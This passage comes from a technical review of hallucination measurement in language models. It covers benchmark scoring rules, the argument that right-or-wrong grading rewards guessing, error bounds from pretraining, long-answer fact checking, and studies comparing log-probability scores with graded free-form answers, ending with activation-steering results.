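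The models' correct rates are almost equal, but GPT-5 abstained on 13% of the questions and o3 on 2%. GPT-5 therefore does better on all the other measures. F1, the main score for SimpleQA Verified, is the harmonic mean of the correct rate and the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly.

Evaluators use the term "hallucination rate" for more than one of these formulas. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, although both models answered 39% of the questions correctly. These rates can't be shares of all questions, because adding 39% to either one gives more than 100%. They can't be shares of attempted questions either. If 64% of Grok 4's attempts were wrong, 36% were right, and it would have had to attempt 108% of the questions to get 39% right.

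The figures fit the fourth formula, which divides wrong answers by all questions that the model did not answer correctly. If that formula was used, Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Reading the 81% as the share of all questions answered wrongly would overestimate that share by more than 30 percentage points.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring rules are one reason models still hallucinate after further training. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the best strategy is to guess, however small p is. Kalai and colleagues named the later version of their paper, published in *Nature*, after this argument.

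"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science knowledge, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, whose judge scores replies from 1 to 10, and even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable reply containing a hallucination.

Their proposed solution is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the penalty therefore has to be

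k = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75% (the preprint gives two, a misprint) and nine at 90%. Some exams for people work the same way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

A higher penalty for wrong answers favors a model that abstains more often. Stating the threshold in the prompt lets a single model adapt to the penalty, so it could be best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt such rules because they think a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence beside the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

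F1 only partly removes the incentive to guess. Answering one more question with a probability p of being right adds 2p to F1's numerator on average and 1 to its denominator, which raises the score whenever p is greater than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 on SimpleQA Verified, at 55.6%, so it would gain by guessing whenever it had more than a 28% chance of being right. This threshold is lower for models with a lower F1. The correct rate among attempted questions can instead reward answering too few questions, because a model could score 100% by answering only the question it is surest of.

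The proof shows which behaviour maximises a score, but not how strongly companies train their models to maximise it. Results on SimpleQA Verified suggest that the pressure to do so is not decisive. Claude Opus 4 abstained on 64.5% of the questions and GPT-5 Mini on 59.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on only 1.1%, although the developers of all three face much the same leaderboards. But abstaining so often lowered Claude Opus 4's ranking. It was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 55.9%, yet it ranked seventh of 13 models by F1.

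### The lower bound on errors

The other half of the argument concerns pretraining, before any benchmark score has an influence. As described earlier, Kalai and colleagues turn a model into a classifier of valid and false statements and relate the classifier's errors to the model's own. The exact inequality is

G ≥ 2R − n_valid / n_false − δ

G is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The numbers of plausible valid and false statements are n_valid and n_false. R is the error rate of a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 / n_false. Half of the classifier's test set is valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half is false statements drawn uniformly at random.

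The last term, δ, measures calibration. If A is the set of statements that the classifier labels valid, δ is the difference between the total probability of A under the model and under the training distribution. The proof also assumes that the training data contain no false statements. Real data do contain some, and Kalai and colleagues expect these false statements to produce even more errors.

The proof needs only a few steps. The classifier makes two kinds of mistake, rejecting valid statements outside A and accepting false ones inside A. Since each kind comes from half of the test set,

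2R = (training probability outside A) + (number of false statements in A) / n_false

Every false statement in A has a model probability above 1 / n_false, so the second term is at most the model's total probability for false statements in A. The first term is at most δ larger than the model's total probability for statements outside A. Those statements are either false or valid, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most n_valid / n_false, because each has a probability of at most 1 / n_false. Adding the two bounds gives 2R ≤ G + n_valid / n_false + δ, which rearranges to the inequality above.

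When each question has its own set of answers, the same bound holds, but its middle term is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of false ones. A question about a birthday has 364 false dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.005. If the classifier were wrong 25% of the time and δ were 0.02, the model would have to give false answers at least 47% of the time.

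The bound is useless for a single pair of one valid and one false answer, because the middle term is then 1 and 2R − 1 is positive only if the classifier does worse than chance. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with one correct option. With two options, the model's error rate is at least the lowest classification error that any version of the model could achieve with any threshold. This result assumes that the model always gives one of the two answers, so that the pair mass is one, which is usually not the case in free-form generation.

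Pretraining should make δ small. It minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training texts, where p(x) is the model's probability for a text x. Suppose we multiplied the probability of everything in A by the same factor and rescaled the total to one. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor. If δ were large, this simple adjustment could reduce the loss, so training should already have made it in a well-trained model. Later stages of training have other objectives, and GPT-4, for example, was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning than before.

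Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They call a fact a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data. A pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of singletons, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts δ, a small term for the number of false answers and

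(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

where N is now the number of training examples. With a million examples this term is 0.12, which reduces the bound from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million it is 0.015. The simple rule of thumb therefore applies only to very large collections of facts.

Kalai and colleagues dispute others' claim that hallucination is inevitable, because one could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Some questions are unanswerable, but a model can abstain from those. A system limited in this way would, however, be a poor model of human language. Kalavasis and colleagues and Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved versions of this trade-off, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid text or fails to produce the full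 range of valid text.

### Checking long answers

A three-way grade does not suit a reply of several paragraphs, which may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Two earlier methods, FActScore from 2023 and SAFE from 2024, split the reply into small claims, search for evidence on each one and have a model decide whether the evidence supports it. The sentence "Charles Darwin, a British naturalist, published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859" contains at least two claims, one about his profession and nationality and one about the book. The evaluator can then calculate

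claim error rate = unsupported claims / all checked claims

According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can produce tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls. Splitting a reply into claims also changes the wording, so it is hard to trace a false claim back to particular words in the reply.

Obeso and colleagues therefore label entities instead, such as people, organisations, places, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, marks each entity in a reply as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They count the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail counts as one if the search finds no evidence for it. They used the labels to train detectors that read a model's internal activations, but an evaluator could also use such labels to calculate a hallucination rate.

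To check the labels, a person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84%. Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At that rate, even a reply with no invented entities would seem to contain some.

FACTS includes two tests that grade the whole reply instead of counting claims. In FACTS Grounding, the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and has to summarise it, rewrite it or answer questions about it. This tests faithfulness to a source rather than knowledge of the world. A reply counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A model could meet this requirement with vague statements, for example that wind energy is good because it is renewable but has some challenges, so the judges also reject replies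 that don't properly address the request.

FACTS Multimodal applies a similar rule to questions about images. Human annotators list the facts that a good answer must include and others that it may include. A reply has to cover the essential facts without contradicting either list, the image or common knowledge. One model's description of a Kay Rosen mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said her name was in white letters in the corner of the mural, when it was in black letters below. Under the SimpleQA Verified rules, this mistake would not have counted because it was in an additional detail.

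Whole-reply grading becomes stricter as replies get longer. If each of a model's claims has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 64% of its replies with 50 claims will contain at least one false claim.

It is unclear how well results for short answers predict results for long ones. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves this question open. Obeso and colleagues found that detectors trained on long texts worked well on short answers, while those trained on short answers did less well on long texts. This suggests that short questions don't capture everything that goes wrong in longer replies, though the evidence is about detectors rather than error rates.

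### Recent benchmark results

The tests use different questions, judges and scoring rules, so their scores are not comparable. The SimpleQA Verified results are from September 2025 and the FACTS results are from December 2025.

| Test | Questions | Judge | Main score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 short questions, answered from memory | GPT-4.1 | F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.6% |
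| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 short questions, answered from memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three grades per reply | Correct rate | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% |
| FACTS Search | 1,884 short questions, answered with web search | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct rate | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% |
| FACTS Grounding | Long answers about a document | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | Replies that are fully supported and address the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% |
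| FACTS Multimodal | About 1,500 questions about images | A model with a list of facts | Replies that cover the essential facts without contradictions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% |

Cheng and colleagues average the four FACTS results into one score, on which Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. A model's results can vary widely across the four benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 73.2% on FACTS Search and 30.6% on FACTS Parametric, which tests answers from memory, while o3 scored 57.1% on FACTS Parametric and 36.2% on FACTS Grounding. A developer whose product summarises documents would learn little from a model's FACTS Parametric score.

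The questions in FACTS Parametric cover topics that interest many users, and Wikipedia contains the answer to each. A wrong answer therefore probably doesn't mean that the fact was missing from the training data. Examples include "kevin abstract hometown" and a question about the boiling point of triphosgene. In FACTS Search, all models use the same search engine, and many questions require several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

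Google researchers developed SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, and Gemini models lead all five tests. For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the reference answers, and three people checked them. Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge with a panel that included o3 and Grok 4. Both produced the same ranking, which makes it less likely that the judge's favouritism explains the result.

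Unusually, *AA-Omniscience* penalises errors in its main score. Only three models scored above zero at its release in November 2025. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort tied for the highest rate of correct answers but lost many points for wrong ones. It got an estimated 49% of questions wrong, which would give it a score of about −10 if each wrong answer subtracted as many points as a correct answer added.

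### What graded replies leave out

The judge scores only the claims that a model writes in response to the evaluator's question. If a long biography leaves out Racim's birthday, the claim error rate can stay low even though the model might make up a date if a user asked for one. A model that includes more obscure details may have a higher error rate even if it can answer more questions correctly. Log-probabilities avoid this problem because the evaluator chooses which facts to test.

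A single reply also shows little about the other answers the model might give. A correct reply can come from a model that gives the right answer 51% of the time or from one that gives it 99% of the time. A false answer with a probability of 5% has only a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent samples. When a model abstains, its reply doesn't show which answer it would have given if the prompt had required a guess.

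For an average over many questions, one sampled reply per question is enough to avoid bias, because the questions on which the model was lucky and those on which it was unlucky tend to balance out. But the average is still imprecise. If h is the measured rate and n the number of questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(h(1 − h) / n)

For GPT-5's correct rate of 55.8% on FACTS Parametric, this gives a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points, as Cheng and colleagues also report. With the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, the margin for a rate near 50% is 3.1 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 9,600 questions. Comparing two models on the same questions can reduce the uncertainty about their difference, because some questions are hard for both, but an intervention that changes the hallucination rate by half a point could still easily go unnoticed.

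## Experiments that score the same models both ways

A model can have a positive log-probability gap and still write a false reply. How often this happens can't be derived from the formulas, so researchers compute the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers and also grade the replies it writes. Several groups have done this since 2023, though most scored something slightly different from the gap between one true and one false answer.

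### True sentences and altered copies

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early evidence that log-probabilities can substitute for grading generated text. Its method, FACTOR, turns a collection of factual texts into a test. The researchers took one sentence from each text and had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, write false versions with as few changes as possible. In one text, a man named Donne finishes a term of office and becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. One false version changes the year to 1987, and in another he declines the position.

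The changes that made a sentence false had to be small, because otherwise a model might give the true sentence a higher probability just because of its style. For the same reason, Muhlgay and colleagues discarded any false version whose average log-probability per token under GPT-2, a small older model, was more than 0.2 below the original's. They checked a sample of the remaining altered Wikipedia sentences by hand and judged 97.6% false and 94.0% fluent.

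The tested model reads the text up to the chosen sentence. The evaluator then scores the true sentence and three false ones by their average log-probability per token. The model passes if the true sentence has the highest score, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time. The best of 17 models, all from 2022 or earlier, passed on 58.0% of 2,994 Wikipedia sentences.

To test whether the score predicts what models write, Muhlgay and colleagues chose GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT-66B (66 billion). The two predict ordinary Wikipedia text about equally well, but OPT-66B passed on 57.7% of the sentences and GPT-J on 53.5%. For each model, the researchers picked 100 pairs of a true and a false sentence in which the true one scored higher, and 100 in which it did not. They then had the model continue the text from the point where the two sentences diverge. For the version in which Donne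 declines the position, the model receives the text ending in "After completing his term, he" and writes the rest.

Three continuations per pair made 1,200 in total. The researchers discarded 14.5% of the samples as unsuitable and labelled the others by hand as true, false or neutral about the altered fact:

| Model | Sentence with the higher score | True | False | Neutral | True claims as a share of true and false ones |
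|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | True | 11.3% | 26.3% | 62.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J | False | 5.4% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 10.5% |
| OPT-66B | True | 21.4% | 24.5% | 54.1% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | False | 2.1% | 42.8% | 55.1% | 4.6% |

The scores clearly help predict whether the text is true. OPT-66B's claims about a fact were ten times as likely to be true when it gave the true sentence the higher score as when it gave the false one the higher score. The rate in the second case, 4.6%, probably rests on only about five true claims, but GPT-J shows a difference in the same direction.

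Even when the true sentence scored higher, both models wrote more false claims than true ones. More than half of all continuations did not address the fact. Muhlgay and colleagues regard this as a weakness of grading generated text, because an evaluator can sample many continuations and learn little about a particular fact. It is also a weakness of the score, which does not indicate whether the model will mention the fact.

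The comparison between the two models also depends on what the evaluator counts. Muhlgay and colleagues weighted the results by how often each model gave the true sentence the higher score. On this basis, 38.8% of OPT-66B's relevant claims were true and 24.8% of GPT-J's, which matches their order on FACTOR. But as a share of all continuations, OPT-66B wrote false claims in 28.4% and GPT-J in 30.5%. OPT-66B therefore wrote many more true claims but only slightly fewer false ones. The experiment compared only two models, one 11 times as large as the other, so it can't establish that FACTOR ranks models correctly in general.

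The design also makes the two measures more likely to agree than they would be in ordinary use. Each continuation starts exactly where the true and false sentences diverge, so the evaluator has already written the words that lead up to the fact, whereas a model answering a user has to write them itself.

### Agreement on individual questions

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several grading methods agree with whether a model's free-form answers are actually correct. It started with the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because software can check whether a written answer equals the correct one. The problems also exist in a multiple-choice version. The model tested was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

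Raw agreement can be misleading. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks every answer as correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time without checking anything. Chandak and colleagues therefore used Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of questions on which the two gradings agree. With p and q for the shares that each grading marks as correct, and s for their average (p + q) / 2, the chance agreement is

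P_e = s² + (1 − s)²

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that marks everything as correct, s is 0.85 and P_e is 0.745, so π is −0.18.

| Grading method | π on MATH |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Checking each option separately | 0.43 |
| LLM judge without a reference answer (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.72 |
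| Answer matching with a small model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |

Cloze scoring agreed least with the truth, and it is the only method in the table that compares the likelihoods of fixed answers, as the log-probability gap does. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose from the options it was shown. In 85% of that test's errors, the model got credit for a question that it answered wrongly without options. This is unsurprising, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it.

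In another test, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was asked for the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands reversibly. The reference answer is zero. Without options, the model calculated 2.89 joules per kelvin. With ten options, it did nearly the same calculation, found no match and chose the nearest number, 3.2. Both answers are wrong, but if the listed correct answer had been 2.9, choosing the nearest number could have earned full credit for a slightly wrong calculation.

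The method that checks options separately required the model to accept the right answer and reject every wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was about 50% by this method, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a π of 0.43 at these averages means that the two methods disagreed on about 28% of the questions, so the similar averages don't show that the methods are nearly interchangeable.

### From mathematics to factual recall

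The result for cloze scoring may not apply to questions such as who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out the steps, while cloze scoring measures the probability of an answer given directly after the question. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the poor agreement. Recalling a name requires no such steps, so the probability of the name right after the question should be more informative.

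FACTOR allows a rough check, because its sentences are mostly about facts. The weighted results imply that OPT-66B gave the true sentence the higher score in about 80% of pairs. Leaving out neutral continuations, the outcomes then divide approximately as follows:

| | Model wrote a true claim | Model wrote a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True sentence had the higher score | 37% | 43% |
| False sentence had the higher score | 1% | 19% |

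The two measures agree in 56% of cases, compared with 52% expected by chance, so π is about 0.1. For GPT-J, π is around zero or slightly negative. These values are as low as the value for cloze scoring on MATH, even though the FACTOR score clearly predicts which claims are likely to be true.

Scott's π is low here because the probabilities favour the truth about twice as often as the model writes it, and π counts a difference in averages as disagreement. The ordinary correlation coefficient, which ignores that difference, is about 0.35 for OPT-66B and 0.2 for GPT-J, a weak to moderate relationship. Chandak and colleagues describe cloze results on MATH as almost independent of the truth, but a low π alone does not prove this, because a score can be useless for estimating how many answers are wrong and still help identify which ones are.

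In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar correlation with questions about maternity and infant care. They gave three models 100 questions in Chinese, once with four options and once asking for an answer in a sentence, and people graded the sentences. All three models did better with options. The correlation between correctness in the two formats was 0.39 for GPT-4 and 0.33 for ChatGLM-6B, a small Chinese model. Li and colleagues also report 0.7 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but they call all three values remarkably low, so this one may be a misprint. The models chose options by generating text, and the researchers did not compare likelihoods here, so the experiment shows the effect of question format alone.

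Chandak and colleagues also tested models beyond mathematics, on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of very difficult science questions. The answers are often words, which software can't check reliably, so two of the researchers compared nearly 800 replies per benchmark with the reference answers. The replies came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without answer options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

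On both benchmarks, the best answer matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and multiple choice and separate checks of each option did worse still. These results extend the case against multiple choice to answers in ordinary language. They are weaker evidence about likelihoods, because Chandak and colleagues discuss cloze scoring only for MATH. Chandak and colleagues also filtered out many questions from law, psychology and history, and the remaining science and engineering questions often require calculation. A direct test of the log-probability gap would need questions that a model can answer from memory in a few words.

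When Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by multiple choice and by answer matching, the order changed. This matters because researchers often need only a correct ranking, which a grading method could provide even if its error rates were wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 dropped considerably once they had to answer without options. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, perhaps because their developers optimise them for conversation. The rankings did not change significantly whether DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B did the matching.

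Answer matching was also no more expensive than multiple choice in these tests. Models wrote longer replies when given options, because they often solved the problem first and then reworked it if their answer was not listed. Scoring fixed candidates by log-probability is still cheaper than both methods because the model doesn't have to write a reply.

### Option letters and written answers

Many benchmarks label the options A to D in the prompt and take the most probable letter as the model's choice. But the model may write a different letter when it generates its answer.

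Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two differ. They asked six instruction-tuned models the questions in MMLU, an older and easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and told them to give only a single letter. A trained classifier read the written replies and identified the chosen option. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the most probable letter and the written choice differed:

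| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy from letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Much of the disagreement is again not visible in the averages. For Llama 2 7B, the letter probabilities and the written replies gave different answers to half the questions, but their accuracies differ by only about 6 percentage points. For Mixtral, they gave different answers to one question in 11, and the accuracies are almost identical.

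Refusals account for part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero on that subject, while its letter probabilities still yielded a choice. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the same model's mismatch rate reached 66.2%, and refusals were again a major cause. When a model refuses, an evaluator who counts a wrong letter as a false statement is therefore counting a claim the model never made to the user.

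The prompt can also affect the letter probabilities more than the written replies. When Wang, Ma and colleagues added a sample question with the answer "C" to the prompt, C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32.1% when the prompt had no sample question and told the model to start with a letter. With the sample question, the choices in the model's written replies were spread much more evenly across the options. An evaluator who relied on the letter probabilities would have mistaken an effect of the prompt for the model's view of the issues.

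A simple explanation for many mismatches is that the evaluator looks at the wrong token. Llama 2 models start their replies with a space, and Google's Gemma 7B often starts by repeating the word "Answer:". Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore also read the probabilities at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma in their follow-up study, *Look at the Text*. This made the letter choices slightly more stable when the researchers altered the questions, but still less stable than the written answers. Gemma's mismatch rate was 56.8%, and its accuracy was 50.8% by written answer and 30.2% by first-token probability.

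A model that knows an answer should give it regardless of the order of the options. *Look at the Text* measures instability as entropy, which is zero if the model chooses the same answer every time and two if it chooses each of four answers equally often. When the options were reordered, the entropy for Llama 2 7B was 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written answers. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which usually started with a letter as instructed, both values were 0.52. The written answers were therefore more stable mainly for models with high mismatch rates.

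Scoring whole options instead of letters does not remove the disagreement. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared letter probabilities, whole-option probabilities and written choices for ten models, with the options in the prompt each time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the whole-option scores agreed with the written choices on fewer than half the questions for nine of the ten models. Accuracy ranged from 12.6% to 60.5% for the written choices but only from 24.7% to 34.6% for the whole-option scores, which therefore missed most of the difference between the best and worst models.

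The direction of the error varied between benchmarks. For the chat version of Llama 2 70B, whole-option scores gave higher accuracy than the written answers on MMLU (61.2% versus 55.5%) but lower accuracy on TruthfulQA (34.6% versus 55.6%). No fixed correction could convert one measure into the other for both benchmarks. Agreement was generally higher for chat models than for base models. Four models were also tested with example questions in the prompt, and their probabilities then agreed less with the answers they wrote without examples.

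Newer models' letter probabilities agree better with their written answers if the prompt is strict. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested eight models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini. People read a sample of 1,000 written replies across several prompt formats and recorded which option each reply gave. Agreement between the letter probabilities and these readings, measured by Cohen's kappa (a statistic similar to Scott's π), averaged 0.94 when the prompt required a fixed answer format and 0.75 when it did not. Scoring letter probabilities doesn't work if the model reasons before answering, which is now common.

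A kappa of 0.94 is good evidence that letter probabilities can replace written choices for a small model with a strict prompt. But the model chooses from a printed list in both cases, so the result isn't evidence about free-form answers. A model could reliably pick Darwin over Wallace, both by letter and in writing, and still give a different name when asked the question without options.

### Knowledge that the replies do not contain

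A model's probabilities may be better evidence of what it has learned than its free-form answers, so a disagreement between the two methods doesn't necessarily count against the probabilities.

Hu and Levy (2023) state their position in their title, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Wang, Ma and colleagues read them as advising researchers not to replace a direct probability measurement with a prompt when the task is easy to express as a probability measurement. Wang, Ma and colleagues accept this advice but consider knowledge tests and surveys harder to express that way. They also object to the common practice of asking a multiple-choice question and reading only the first token of the answer, because it mixes prompting with probability measurement and may represent neither well.

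A pair of candidate answers about a simple fact seems to meet Hu and Levy's condition, because the evaluator can read both probabilities directly. But even a perfect measurement would justify a claim only about the model's probabilities, not about its free-form answers.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested directly whether models have factual knowledge that they do not express. They define a model's knowledge of an answer by a score K, which extends pairwise accuracy to many candidates:

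K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

Gekhman and colleagues compared four ways to score an answer, three based on output probabilities and one on internal activations. The first two were the answer's probability after the question and the same probability adjusted for length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score. For the fourth, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations.

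The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, each model wrote one answer by greedy decoding and 1,000 by sampling at a temperature of 1. An LLM judge compared the answers with the reference answer. If the samples did not include the reference answer, the researchers added it to the candidates.

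One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, compared with 0.012 for "Volvo", the answer the judge accepted as correct. The log-probability of "Volvo" minus that of "BMW" is about −4.1. If the false answer were instead "BMW Group", which had a probability of 0.001, the gap would be about +2.5. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so a sampled reply would still be "BMW" about three quarters of the time.

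Comparing all the candidates makes the result depend less on which ones the evaluator chooses. The question had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs. The correct answer had the higher probability in three of them, so K was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was correct raised K to 0.625, and the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. The model therefore held information that pointed to the right company, although its most likely reply was wrong.

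This pattern appeared for all three models and all four types of question. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best score based on output probabilities, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B. Among the output scores, the probability of "True" always did best. A model can give a correct answer a low probability as a reply and still recognise it when the evaluator proposes it, which supports the idea that some of a model's knowledge doesn't appear in its replies.

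But an answer's own probability was a poor guide to what a model knew. In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. An answer with a probability of just 0.3% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so the missing answers must mostly have been less likely than that. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates and counted the questions on which every correct answer ranked above every wrong one. This count never rose when they ranked the candidates by probability, but it rose considerably when they used the probe. In 7.2% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though no sample was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

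The log-probability gap is more similar to the answer probabilities in this experiment than to the probe, so hidden knowledge is a weak argument for using the gap. The probe was also tested only on fairly small models and four kinds of fact, with one wording of each question. A probe trained on labelled answers can show that the activations contain useful information, but the model may be unable to use that information when it writes.

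Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved when each score was used to choose the answer. Greedy decoding was correct on 21.2% of the questions on average. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this only to 22.3%, while the probe's choice was correct 23.7% of the time. When they added the reference answer to samples that lacked it, the probe's choice was correct on 32.0%. Most of this improvement over greedy decoding was unattainable in practice, because the model never generated the answers that the probe would have chosen.

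## Experiments that change a model and then measure it

The log-probability gap could show whether an intervention reduces hallucination even if it is a poor measure of how often a model hallucinates. If the gap overstates the model's truthfulness by the same amount before and after the intervention, the error cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other. To test this, a researcher has to change a model and compare the change in the gap with the change in the judge's scores for its free-form answers.

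Some experiments steer a model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. Others edit the model, rewriting some of its weights to replace a single fact. Still others keep the weights and use a new decoding method, which changes how the model's probabilities are turned into text. Few of these experiments measure hallucination with both log-probability gaps and judge-scored free-form answers, and some of the most informative results come from tests that are similar but not identical to the log-probability gap.

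### Steering against hallucination

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In contrastive activation addition, researchers look for the direction in which these numbers change when a model chooses a hallucinated answer over an accurate one. They can then push the activations along that direction or against it.

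Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried this on the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. They had GPT-4 write questions with two options, one accurate and one hallucinated. One question asks what evidence there is that the Marauder's Map, a magical object from Harry Potter, helped bring the United States into the First World War. The accurate option rejects the premise, and the hallucinated one praises the map's "invaluable intelligence".

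For each question, the researchers ran the model once with the letter of the hallucinated option at the end and once with the letter of the accurate one. The steering vector v is the average difference in activations at that letter:

v = average of (a_hallucinated − a_accurate)

Because the two texts differ only in the final letter, the subtraction removes most of what the question itself contributes. When the model answers a new question, the researchers add the vector at every position after the prompt:

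a_new = a + λv

A multiplier λ of +1 pushes the model towards hallucination and −1 pushes it away. Panickssery and colleagues kept the multipliers small because large ones made the text worse.

They built the vector from 1,000 questions and tested it on 50 others. In the multiple-choice test, they recorded the probability of the letter for the hallucinated option. In the open test, they removed the options, let the model answer in its own words and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 0 (entirely accurate) to 10 (completely made up). They also fine-tuned copies of the model, which means that they trained it further, to choose either the accurate or the hallucinated letter. The results for the version with 7 billion parameters were:

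| Model | Steering | Probability of the hallucinated letter | GPT-4 rating of open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Away from hallucination | 0.39 | 2.60 |
| Original | None | 0.81 | 3.28 |
| Original | Towards hallucination | 0.90 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned on accurate letters | Away from hallucination | 0.31 | 3.02 |
| Fine-tuned on accurate letters | None | 0.32 | 3.96 |
| Fine-tuned on accurate letters | Towards hallucination | 0.32 | 4.22 |
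| Fine-tuned on hallucinated letters | Away from hallucination | 1.00 | 4.14 |
| Fine-tuned on hallucinated letters | None | 1.00 | 5.12 |
| Fine-tuned on hallucinated letters | Towards hallucination | 1.00 | 5.80 |

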